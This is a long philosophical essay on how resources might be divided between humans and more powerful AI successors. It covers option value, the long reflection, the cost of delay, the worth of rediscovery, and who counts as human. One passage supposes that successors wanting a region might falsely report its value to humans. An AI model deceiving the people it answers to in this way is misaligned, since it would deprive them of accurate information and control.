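Several writers have made this objection in a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive partly because later generations can decide more wisely whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reply that later generations must then be better than us in their values, their understanding of the facts, or their willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. They would also have to meet a fairly high standard in all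 three to refrain from settling space. Most of the harm in possible futures probably comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not meet that standard. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still find some option value. It is 0.07 in one of their models, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

Siebe Rozendal (2019) makes the same point in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis. He argues that option value requires later generations to be both able and willing to change course, but if they are wise and coordinated enough for that, the future was probably going well already. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this argument.

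The post also includes a partial defence by Lukas Gloor, who thinks people often exaggerate option value but that it still matters. Later generations will know more, and some risks will remain even after careful thought. A commenter on *The option value of civilization* compares this option value to owning a fraction of a financial option, where the fraction is the chance that altruists will be in control. A smaller chance reduces the value but doesn't eliminate it.

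The worked example supports the commenter, but the value of waiting depends heavily on how the region is used in the meantime. Let *q* be the chance that the later choice is impartial, and suppose that otherwise the successors keep the region. Holding it idle is worth 10 + 15*q*, which exceeds 20 only if *q* is above two-thirds. Reversible use is worth 20 + 15*q*, which exceeds 20 for any *q* above zero. So if humans distrust their successors, they should be reluctant to ask them to leave a region idle, but they risk little value by asking for reversible use.

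Rozendal's argument that good decision-makers would seldom need the option is also weaker when applied to dividing resources. A wise civilisation would rarely have reason to end itself, but wise successors could easily misjudge what humans will be able to do with a region. If they commit the region irreversibly because 20 is more than 19.4, they miss the 35 they could have had. Option value protects humans against well-meaning successors who decide too early, but gives almost no protection against successors who don't care about them.

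### Whether the successors already know

More capable successors might not need to wait. If they knew at the start what human use would be worth, they could hold the region for humans if that value was 60 and begin using it at once if it was 2. Even if all their use were irreversible, this policy would be worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 on average, compared with 25 for holding the region idle until everyone knew.

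This is a good objection to waiting for humans to rediscover facts that the successors already have, but it does not justify a freeze, since humans would still receive the region 30% of the time. Humans would also need some way to check the answer, because successors who wanted the region could report a value of 2 whether or not it was true.

*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option value from uncertainty about future preferences. Some of the information about future human preferences may not exist yet, because those preferences would depend on what people had become by then. Successors might predict them by simulating centuries of human development, but a simulation accurate enough to do this might contain people who lived through those centuries. In that case, the successors would have let humans develop inside the simulation.

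Other information comes only from trying. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that can happen without a project from learning that requires the project to start, such as drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They think the first kind is more common in decisions about conservation, where biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. Learning the value of human life around another star may be of the second kind, because people can study the star from a distance but cannot know what kind of society they would build there.

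The case for some early use is stronger when learning depends on use. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study an investor who learns faster by investing more, and find that under some conditions the best strategy is to invest gradually. In the two-period example, if humans can learn the region's value only through a trial settlement on a tenth of it, the successors can use the rest reversibly in the meantime. Even if the trial produces nothing but this information, the total is 9 + 25, or 34. Without the trial, the best available total is 29.4.

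### Delay without a permanent title

Showing that one choice is irreversible doesn't settle how to allocate a region, because every choice closes off something. If the region is left idle, its starlight is lost for good, and if it is given permanently to humans, the successors can't use it. The OECD notes the same difficulty in climate policy, where money spent on prevention may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens during a delay can't be undone either.

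The losses can still differ greatly in size and in how far anyone can repair them. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes points of no return from ordinary choices, after which people can apologise, compensate or retreat with some loss. Losing a thousand years of light from a star that will shine for billions more is permanent but small. Filling the region with minds that nobody may evict is much closer to a point of no return.

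Delay may also harm some beings more than the totals reflect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexible choices holds widely but can fail when decision-makers are very unwilling to accept less now for more later. Successors who needed power immediately to stay alive might be in that position, which is another reason to let them use a region while humans wait.

The argument supports keeping the choice open, not giving humans a permanent title. Suppose the high value of human use is 25 instead of 60. If the successors use the region reversibly and humans then take it regardless of what has been learned, the total is 10 + 8.9, or 18.9, which is worse than permanent use by the successors. If the region instead goes to whichever use turns out to be better, the total is 24.5. Keeping the choice open is best whether the high value is 25 or 60, but a guaranteed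 human title beats permanent use by the successors only when it is 60. The same reasoning counts against a permanently fixed reserve, because a promise never to enlarge the human share commits everything outside it to the successors before anyone knows what humans could do with more.

How much territory must stay open depends on what people hope to learn. If they want to know how much a steady human population could use well, one galaxy would probably be plenty, and successors could settle the others without closing off much for humans. But people might discover that the successors feel nothing, or that the successors' way of using galaxies has no value. Settlement would then have been a mistake in every region the successors had reached, and keeping one galaxy open out of about 20 billion would save almost nothing. Guarding against that mistake would require delaying irreversible settlement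 everywhere, as supporters of a long reflection propose.

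## A long reflection by humans

The long reflection is a proposed long, safe period in which people would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy. Toby Ord makes it the middle stage of a plan for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the passages quoted in *What is existential security*, people would first make the risk of extinction or permanent collapse low and keep it low. They would then reflect, and only afterwards try to fulfil their potential.

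Safety comes first because a small risk of extinction becomes a near certainty if it lasts long enough. With a risk of *p* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) cites Ord's estimates that the risk was 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and is 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. Humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years at the lower rate and about one chance in 80 million at the higher rate.

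Supporters disagree about how long the reflection should last. Ord suggests centuries or more, according to the reference page *Long reflection*. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several other early statements of the idea. The research agenda of Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute mentions perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years in one interview, and suggested a million years in another.

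MacAskill compares the long reflection to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years equals about seven hours of an 80-year life. His main reason for waiting is that thoughtful people have confidently held terrible beliefs. Aristotle worked hard on ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some beliefs that are just as bad, and they could carry them to other stars.

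MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it knows yet what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile, as judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify.

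That definition is of limited help to humans because it doesn't specify who must take part. On a theory that counts everyone's well-being equally, successors heading for an excellent future could live in a viatopia while humanity stayed in a static reserve. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs is more helpful. It includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging debate so that better arguments win.

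### From a claim to think to a claim on resources

Most of these proposals assume that people will control what happens after the reflection. Beside successors who hold most of the power, people would need a separate argument that anyone should wait for them:

1. Humanity has not settled what it values.
2. The successors may reach conclusions that humans would not.
3. Reflection takes time, peace and perhaps better minds.
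4. Reflection is idle if nobody can act on its conclusions.

If all four are true, humans have a claim to resources that stay available until they have finished thinking.

The first premise is easy to accept because people disagree about how much animals matter, whether it is good to create more happy lives and whether pleasure is worth more than achievement. *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further and argues that humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. If this is right, people have plenty to work out but might do it badly.

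Humans could even end up with worse values than they have now. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might undo lucky gains such as the abolition of slavery. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. *The Precipice* adds that an idea's truth is only one of the things that help it spread, but that rigorous debate makes truth count for more. A reserve where the successors controlled what people could read would therefore give humans time to reflect, but not the other conditions for reflecting well.

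How long people need to reflect depends on how much of the thinking others can do for them. Ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years would do 10¹⁴ years of thinking. Digital minds running at human speed on 20 watts each could do the same in about four days if they used all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought notes that a superintelligent society might not need to reflect for long in calendar time. However, some questions take years to answer, however many minds are available. Nobody can learn in four days how children turn out under a new kind of family, unless the minds involved run much faster than human ones. People would also need time to understand the results before they could judge them.

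The argument relies on the fourth premise to get from a claim to reflection to a claim on resources, but that premise is only partly true. People could act on many conclusions without more territory, for example by treating animals better or changing how they raise children. They may also value understanding what is good even when they can't do much about it. But if they concluded that humanity should live around many stars, and successors had already filled every star within reach, it would be too late to act on that conclusion.

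Even then, having views about the whole cosmos would not entitle humans to own it. Citizens can debate and vote on their country's budget without owning the money. Similarly, human reflection might justify reserving some resources for humans and having the successors listen to their views about the rest.

### Why not leave it to the successors?

A reader of MacAskill's essay asks whether a safe superintelligence would answer these questions far better than humans. MacAskill had considered a similar idea in an interview that MichaelA quotes. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them produce arguments, and perhaps new experiences that people could learn from, while humans made the judgements. Alternatively, people could hand over the decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

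Whether this division of labour makes sense depends on what values are. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, as mathematical truths seem to, wiser successors would probably find them first. People might still want to check the answers, but checking an ethical argument may be much harder than checking a proof, and the successors might be able to make almost any conclusion sound convincing.

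If what is valuable for people depends instead on what they would want after careful thought, successors who reflected on their own values would be answering a different question. To predict the human answer, they might have to simulate the people who reach it, just as they might to predict future human preferences.

The second premise is therefore strongest if values depend on who holds them. But in that case, everyone else has less reason to follow human conclusions. If people discovered that human flourishing requires wilderness and long friendships, they would have a good reason to organise their own share that way, but the successors would have little reason to create wilderness in other galaxies.

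### Whether there is an answer to find

If values depend on reflection, they may also depend on how the reflection goes. Suppose two identical towns have the same library, but one starts with the books on animal suffering and the other with the books on art and religion. After a thousand years, both have read everything, but each thinks the other has reached the wrong conclusions. More information can't settle their disagreement, because both towns already have all of it. To settle it by asking which order of reading a wiser person would choose, they would first have to agree on how to become wiser.

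It is also unclear how much the people doing the reflecting can change before their conclusions stop being about human values. A mind that knew every relevant fact might want things nobody alive today could understand. Some people would trust it because it knew more, while others would regard it as a stranger.

Stocker doubts that people would agree even on familiar ideals. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine goods can conflict. Classical and Christian ideals have shaped the same societies for two thousand years without anyone fully reconciling them. MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists.

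Reflection could still be worthwhile without full agreement. Both towns might reject cruelty and discover that a plan they once liked would cause enormous suffering. Where they still disagreed, they could use their resources in different ways. MacAskill suggests dividing the universe equally among 10 billion people and letting them trade. He thought this might give each person a thousand galaxies, but that was much too high because he assumed a total of ten trillion. Ord's figure of 20 billion affectable galaxies would give each person two.

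Disagreement affects how the reflection should end, because it might never finish if everyone had to agree first. Stocker asks why people who managed to start a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop it. Another reader of MacAskill's essay would be happy for it to continue indefinitely and proposes that society always treat its answers as provisional. This is possible if people can act on what they have learned so far, but a region reserved until they reach a final answer would stay empty forever.

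### Safety, control and stagnation

Stocker's main objection is that people can't become safe without first making the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, and thinking well enough might require human enhancement. Both could be irreversible, and both are the kind of step that a long reflection should examine. *Long reflection* describes the resulting criticism that humanity's future doesn't divide neatly into a stage for safety and a stage for thought.

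In a world run by successors, the largest of these decisions has already been made. Successors could prevent a human nuclear war, so people might be safe enough to reflect without setting up a world government. But another of Stocker's arguments becomes more worrying. He suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, and that philosophers in a long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly. People who relied on successors for food, medicine and protection would have a strong incentive to conclude that depending on them was a good way to live.

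Stocker also expects someone to break the agreement. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains enormously, each group has a reason to leave early, and the fear that others will do so strengthens that reason. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. Humans in a reserve probably couldn't join such a race, but rival groups of successors might. A pause across the whole affectable universe would therefore need all these groups to cooperate, while a pause in one region would be easier to monitor.

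Robin Hanson made a related objection in 2021. He argued that large changes in society mostly come from many small choices that point the same way, and within decades they can become too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a much more intrusive government than preventing a few specific disasters. People might also get used to a static world and come to admire it. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

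This is a strong objection to holding human society still, but humans could claim time to reflect without doing that. Languages, customs and forms of family life can change irreversibly without using up the resources of distant stars. The restrictions would mostly apply to settling new territory, and so to the successors, with perhaps a few rules about changes that would affect every human at once. Hanson's worry about a veto remains. A fixed end date would help, though a treaty enforced for thousands of years could itself lock people into a bad arrangement.

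Stagnation could also damage the reflection itself. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, by a forum writer called Larks, warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Friedman's evidence that stagnation makes people less tolerant supports this concern.

A long reflection may also be unfair to those who live through it. At today's lifespans, about a trillion people would be born during a 10,000-year reflection. Stocker doubts that so many generations would, or should, sacrifice their own interests for people in the remote future. These generations would sacrifice much less if medicine and living standards kept improving. The case for a long reflection is therefore a poor argument for freezing human life at its present level, even temporarily.

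### The price of waiting

The best-known estimate of what delay costs comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and assumes that it has 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds the supercluster could support is therefore

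*10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸*.

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. His more cautious estimate, which assumes only biological humans, with 10 billion living around each star, is still more than 10¹³ potential lives lost a second.

Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of total failure ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses less than 1% of what they could support. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He adds that people who care mainly about those already alive should worry more about speed, because some of them will die of old age while they wait.

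Delay also causes a separate loss, because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, a delay of 10,000 years would put about two parts in a million of the affectable universe out of reach. It would take 50 million years to lose 1%. The table gives both estimates for the proposed lengths of the reflection, taking "centuries" to mean 300 years. The numbers of galaxies are ranges because Ord's figures are rounded.

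| Length of delay | Part of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Potential lives lost in the Virgo Supercluster, digital | The same, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.000006% | 900–1,200 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 30,000–40,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3–4 million | 10⁴² | 10²⁷ |

Stars also keep burning during the delay. In 10,000 years, a star like the Sun, with about 5 billion years left, loses another two parts in a million of its remaining light. This brings the total loss from a 10,000-year delay to about four parts in a million.

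This is still an immense loss in absolute terms, but the possible gain from waiting is on the same scale, since better values could improve what happens in every remaining galaxy. Ord argues that waiting a single year is worthwhile if it improves the outcome by one part in 5 billion. A utilitarian who adds up well-being without limit can accept this reasoning too, because both the loss and the gain grow with the number of galaxies.

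That comparison assumes the reflection will guide what happens everywhere. If the successors would apply human conclusions only to the human share, the calculation changes. Let *d* be the fraction of value lost by waiting, *f* the human fraction of all resources and *g* the proportional improvement that reflection brings to the human share. If everyone waits, the delay is worthwhile only when

*f × g > d*.

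Suppose the human share is one galaxy like the Milky Way, with about a billionth of the starlight within reach. With *d* at four parts in a million, reflection would have to make that share 4,000 times as valuable to justify a universal delay. If only the human share waits, the gain and the loss both scale with that share, so the condition becomes *g > d*. Any improvement above four parts in a million is then enough. The Milky Way would also avoid the part of the loss due to cosmic expansion, because it is not receding from Earth.

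Humans could still ask the successors to wait everywhere if the successors might learn something from them. A one-in-a-thousand chance that human conclusions would improve the whole future by 1% is worth ten parts in a million of the future's value, more than twice what a 10,000-year delay would lose. But the successors could reach many of the same insights by reflecting themselves, probably in much less time, so only the insights they could not reach without humans count in favour of the extra delay.

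## Achievement and discovery when the answers are already known

If AI successors could reach almost every human insight sooner, human research would seldom tell them anything new. Research could still be a large part of what people want room to do. Many people value making discoveries and doing difficult things, but this supports a claim to room to develop only if those activities keep their worth when successors have already done them long ago.

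Suppose a physicist works for thirty years and derives a law that the successors have known for centuries. The main theories of achievement imply that she has accomplished something remarkable, though discovering it first might have been better.

### Effort, skill and games

The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that achieving something means bringing it about competently through a difficult process, by which she means one that takes effort. Success by luck isn't competent, as in Epoché Magazine's example of a student who accidentally circles the right answer on a test. Bradford thinks achievement is valuable because it exercises reason and the will together.

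The physicist meets both conditions. The successors' knowledge doesn't make her work easier unless she looks up the answer. A successor might do the same derivation in a millisecond, but Bradford allows difficulty to depend on who is doing the task. A piece of music, for example, can be difficult for violinists in general and easy for one virtuoso.

Effort is probably not the whole explanation, since a poet may write something wonderful without struggling. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that effort-based theories focus too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can fully exercise any of several human capacities. The physicist's achievement has value on this theory too, because its value depends on what she does with her own abilities.

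Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper defends a life of play. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude” Essential for Playing* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a player pursues a goal that makes sense outside the game, obeys rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, and accepts those rules because they make the game possible. Golfers, for example, hit the ball with clubs although they could carry it to the hole, because they want to play golf.

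Suits imagines a utopia where people can immediately have anything they want. Hurka (2019) says in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* that this includes a complete scientific understanding of the universe. Suits thinks people would eventually go back to building houses by hand, for the sake of the skill. *According to the Map, We've Only Gone Four Inches* quotes a description of another inhabitant, who leaves the answers in the computers and does the experiments herself. Her research is a game by Suits's definition, and so is the physicist's if the physicist could have asked a successor for the answer.

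Suits himself was uneasy about this utopia. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell describes it as collapsing almost as soon as Suits imagines it. In the Grasshopper's final vision, people who learn that they have only been playing games decide that their lives were worthless.

In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing. Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that choosing one because it is difficult adds a further good. Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play. His view could make the physicist's work worthwhile even if she never succeeded, but it is a weaker basis for a claim to progress, since people could play chess forever at the present scale.

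### What being first would add

Even Hurka doesn't think games are as good as achievements that help someone. He would admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. If pressing a button cured every disease, people could still practise medicine as a game, but they would lose the extra value of curing patients who would otherwise have stayed ill.

Philosophers who write about automation call a similar loss an "achievement gap", which occurs when a machine takes over the most important part of a job and leaves the worker with something peripheral. They judge an achievement partly by the value of its result, and by that standard the physicist's work is worth less than a first discovery. They also point out that people don't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Few of us admire an accountant for refusing to use a calculator. Rediscovery is easier to defend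 when it provides something that looking up the answer doesn't, such as skill or a better grasp of the subject.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem from work to private life. It distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs people's labour, from deep redundancy, in which people no longer need effort even for their own ends. For example, a pill could keep them as fit as exercise would, and a machine could put knowledge straight into their heads, so someone who studied physics only to know physics would have no reason to study. Bostrom thinks people could still adopt goals that require their own effort, or keep up traditions that count only if people themselves continue them.

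Originality is more complicated than usefulness, because a discovery can be new to the world, to a community or only to the person who makes it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, working in near isolation before 1913, rediscovered many results that European mathematicians already knew. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, thought this work showed extraordinary ability but regretted how long Ramanujan had spent on it. The regret makes sense because Ramanujan could have spent that time finding results that were new to everyone. If successors had already found everything within human reach, the physicist would have no such alternative, so her rediscovery would not deprive the world of any original work.

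Human science would also remain important because people who understood physics or medicine could check what the successors told them about the safety of a drug or the value of a distant region. The successors might have known the same results for centuries, but people would have a source for them that the successors did not control.

### Two test cases

In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him all truth in one hand and only the drive to search for it in the other. He chose the drive, even though it came with the condition that he would always be wrong.

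Theories of achievement do not fully support Lessing. Bradford and Hurka both hold that achievement requires success, and a search that always ends in error never succeeds. The physicist is much better off, because she searches and then finds the truth. Lessing's choice is also more attractive in theology than in medicine, where other people would suffer from his mistakes.

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research and share their findings through a neural link that ordinary people can't use. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal in 25 years, and human scientists now try to work out how metahuman inventions function. The editorial defends this work, partly because it might one day show ordinary people how to raise their own intelligence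 gradually. It adds that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no smarter than the journal's readers.

The scientists in the story still do useful work, but only because the metahumans don't explain themselves. If each invention came with a clear manual, people could learn far more, but the scientists would lose their puzzles. Chiang's story illustrates how human research could stay useful beside greater minds, but it is a weak reason to keep those minds silent.

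### Knowing a result and understanding it

A person can know that a law is true without understanding why. Hurka illustrates the difference with a simple model that he admits is artificial. Each item of knowledge is worth one unit, plus one more for every other item it helps to explain. Seven unconnected facts, such as the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches, are worth 7 units. If the seven items are instead a law that explains two principles, each of which explains two facts, then the law is worth 7 units, each principle 3 and each fact 1, for a total of 17.

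A structure of this kind with *n* levels contains *2ⁿ − 1* items, and its value is

*(n − 1) × 2ⁿ + 1*.

With ten levels, 1,023 items are worth 9,217 units, about nine times what they would be worth if they were unconnected. An eleventh level would more than double the total, to 20,481. On this model, people whose understanding stops growing lose a great deal, even if they can look up any fact. The value is the same whether or not someone else understood the subject first.

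Mathematicians faced the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why long before AI successors were a possibility. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check almost 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought that few of them seriously doubted the theorem, but that they wanted a proof people could understand.

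Thurston also described how he had accidentally driven other mathematicians out of a field. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that others left the subject and warned students to avoid it. He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers had proved theorems without giving readers an easy way into his thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching the background, and many others went on to prove theorems of their own.

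Successors who published only finished results could have the same effect on every human science. Good teaching would prevent some of the damage, since people can understand relativity without having discovered it. But people would still need difficult problems of their own if they wanted achievement as well as understanding.

### Evidence from Go and chess

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the history of the board game Go, by four games to one. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, he could no longer be at the top.

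Other professionals kept playing and improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used 58 billion alternative game patterns, generated by a superhuman program, to compare each player's chances of winning after the actual move with the chances after the program's choice. Human moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

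Some of this may be imitation, since a move that is new to the records of human games can still come from a machine. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined about 750,000 professional moves and found the greatest improvement early in the game, when players can most easily memorise a program's recommendations. Younger players improved more than older ones.

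Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions illustrating them. The players solved similar positions better than before. Four people are too few to establish much, but the study suggests that experts can learn ideas as well as individual moves from a stronger machine.

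Together these studies are good evidence that superior machines need not end human progress. They are weaker evidence about whether scientists would stay motivated, because tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, while no such rule would stop a physicist from asking a machine for the answer.

### Growing up beside greater minds

Lee's complaint was about rank, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the same problem could affect all of humanity. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he criticises the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about 400 years, but they don't grow more intelligent, and if they want something, a Mind tells them how to get it. They play complicated games that leave no lasting mark on their lives.

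Banks writes that the Culture justifies its comfortable life by helping less advanced societies. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this better and faster without humans. Such help also cannot give life a lasting purpose, because eventually nobody will be left to help.

Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch and hardly needs the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He then asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and opportunities with or without the Minds. He expects many to prefer a world where humans are still the main characters.

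Yudkowsky wants people to grow into Minds themselves at a "eudaimonic rate", a pace of growth that makes for a good life. In the meantime, superintelligences with feelings and ambitions would not compete with humans. Much of this is advice about what to create, so it comes too late once successors hold most of the power. But the successors could still agree not to compete with humans in certain places or activities.

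A commenter, Zubon, objected that whoever grew fastest would overshadow everyone else. Among billions of people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately, and that person could make all other human effort unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested separating people who grew too fast or slowing their experience of time.

The second remedy has drawbacks when people grow at different rates. Suppose one person's abilities grow by 4% for each year they experience and another's by 2%. To keep them level, the faster learner would have to run at half speed, and so would experience only 50 years in each century. The two would also find it hard to hold a conversation. Another reader pointed out that if growth rates differed, people would have an incentive to modify themselves to grow faster, and could end up competing to raise the eudaimonic rate.

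Zubon's objection defeats any promise that nobody will be overshadowed, because being a main character is a positional good, and most people have never had it. One reader mentions Banks's later novel *Look to Windward*, in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and compares it to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could reach the summit.

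That answer should satisfy people who care about the music or the climb more than about being the best. It does not satisfy Lee, and no division of resources could. Yudkowsky has a stronger complaint, about a future in which people's choices make no difference to what happens to them, and successors could largely meet it by leaving human affairs to humans.

### Whether successors should withhold answers

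In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines a future where talking about science in public is as rude as revealing the end of a film. He included the idea because it shocked him, as someone who had always valued science as public knowledge. Successors could similarly protect human discovery by withholding their answers. Alternatively, they could give answers on request or publish everything.

Withholding answers would make human discoveries useful again, at least to other humans. But the scarcity would be artificial, and it would harm the people who needed the answers. Hurka and Tasioulas cite the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no pain. Few people would keep patients ill to preserve the value of compassion or discovery, so cures and warnings of danger should be public.

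Keeping people ignorant changes what they are doing, even where nobody suffers. Hurka mentions a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would use a machine if he had one. A physicist who wants the answer and can't get it is in the same position. If the successors also hid that they knew the answer, she could spend her life wrongly believing she was the first to find it.

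Publishing everything respects people's freedom but makes the answers hard to avoid. Giving answers only on request is better, though one person's question could spoil a problem for everyone. If 10,000 people work on a problem and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of asking in a given year, the chance that none of them asks that year is about one in 22,000. The problem isn't spoiled for the others if whoever asks keeps the answer private, as people usually do with the ending of a film. Research groups could also agree to work without help for a fixed period, or ask for a hint.

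In most sciences, leaving people free to make discoveries also means letting them have instruments. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of roughly 150 million watts. A laboratory that used a thousand times as much would need less than 1% of the energy humanity uses now. The successors could allow many such projects while giving up very little. Humans would need a much larger share only for discoveries that require enormous machines or travel to other stars.

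## Enhancement, uploading and who holds the human claim

Some discoveries may be beyond any human brain, however good the instruments, so some people would want to enhance themselves. Others might choose uploading, which means running a copy of their mind on a computer. An agreement that sets resources aside for "humanity" needs a rule for whether these people still share the claim to those resources.

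### Four tests of membership

There are at least four plausible tests:

- **Species.** Members are living organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*.
- **Continuity of persons.** Members are the people who hold the claim at the start, for as long as they remain the same people.
- **Descent with endorsement.** Members are minds that originate in human civilisation, but very alien ones count only if humanity accepts them after careful thought. Nesov uses "humanity" in roughly this way in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*.
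- **Culture or values.** Members are all those who share enough of human culture or human values.

| Case | Species | Continuity | Descent with endorsement | Culture or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited child | Yes, unless the edits are very extensive | Needs a separate rule for births | Yes | Yes, after growing up among people |
| Person with memory implants | Yes | Yes, if enough memory and character remain | Yes | Yes |
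| Gradual upload | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Copied upload, with the original still alive | No | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| AI trained on human writing | No | No | Only if people accept it | Possibly |

The species test is the easiest to apply, but its results can be cruel. Someone who slowly replaced failing brain cells with electronic ones would lose the claim at some point, even if they still loved the same people and remembered the same childhood.

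The culture test has the opposite fault. Successors that learned from human writing might know human literature better than any person does. If that knowledge made them members, they could claim most of the human share, and humans would have no separate protection. The test would also need an exception for newborns, who have no culture yet.

The continuity test protects individuals well but makes no provision for children, because no child, gene-edited or not, is the continuation of an earlier person. Under this test, the last holder of the human claim would die in little more than a century at today's lifespans.

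Descent with endorsement covers all five cases, but the results depend on who endorses. Parents might approve of a child slightly different from themselves, and so might each later generation, even if the hundredth generation would have horrified the first parents. New members could also take over the decision. If 8 billion people admitted 9 billion AI systems and later admissions went to a majority vote, the AI systems could outvote the people.

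If every copy of an uploaded person had a full share, one person could claim about half of all shares by making 8 billion copies. At 20 watts each, the copies would use less than 1% of the energy humanity uses now.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man called Dave whose brain survives being copied, leaving both a BioDave and a DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and that DigiDave has some rights but not those. But Dave may survive as both, in which case it is unclear why only one should keep the house. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person. An agreement can avoid the question by requiring copies to divide the original's portion between them.

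### Whether small steps erase the line

A more radical argument holds that humans and successors have no separate claims to begin with:

1. Everyone alive today holds part of the human claim.
2. No small change to a person ends their membership.
3. Enough small changes could turn a person into a being just like a successor.
4. So beings just like successors can hold the human claim, and there is no line between the two groups.

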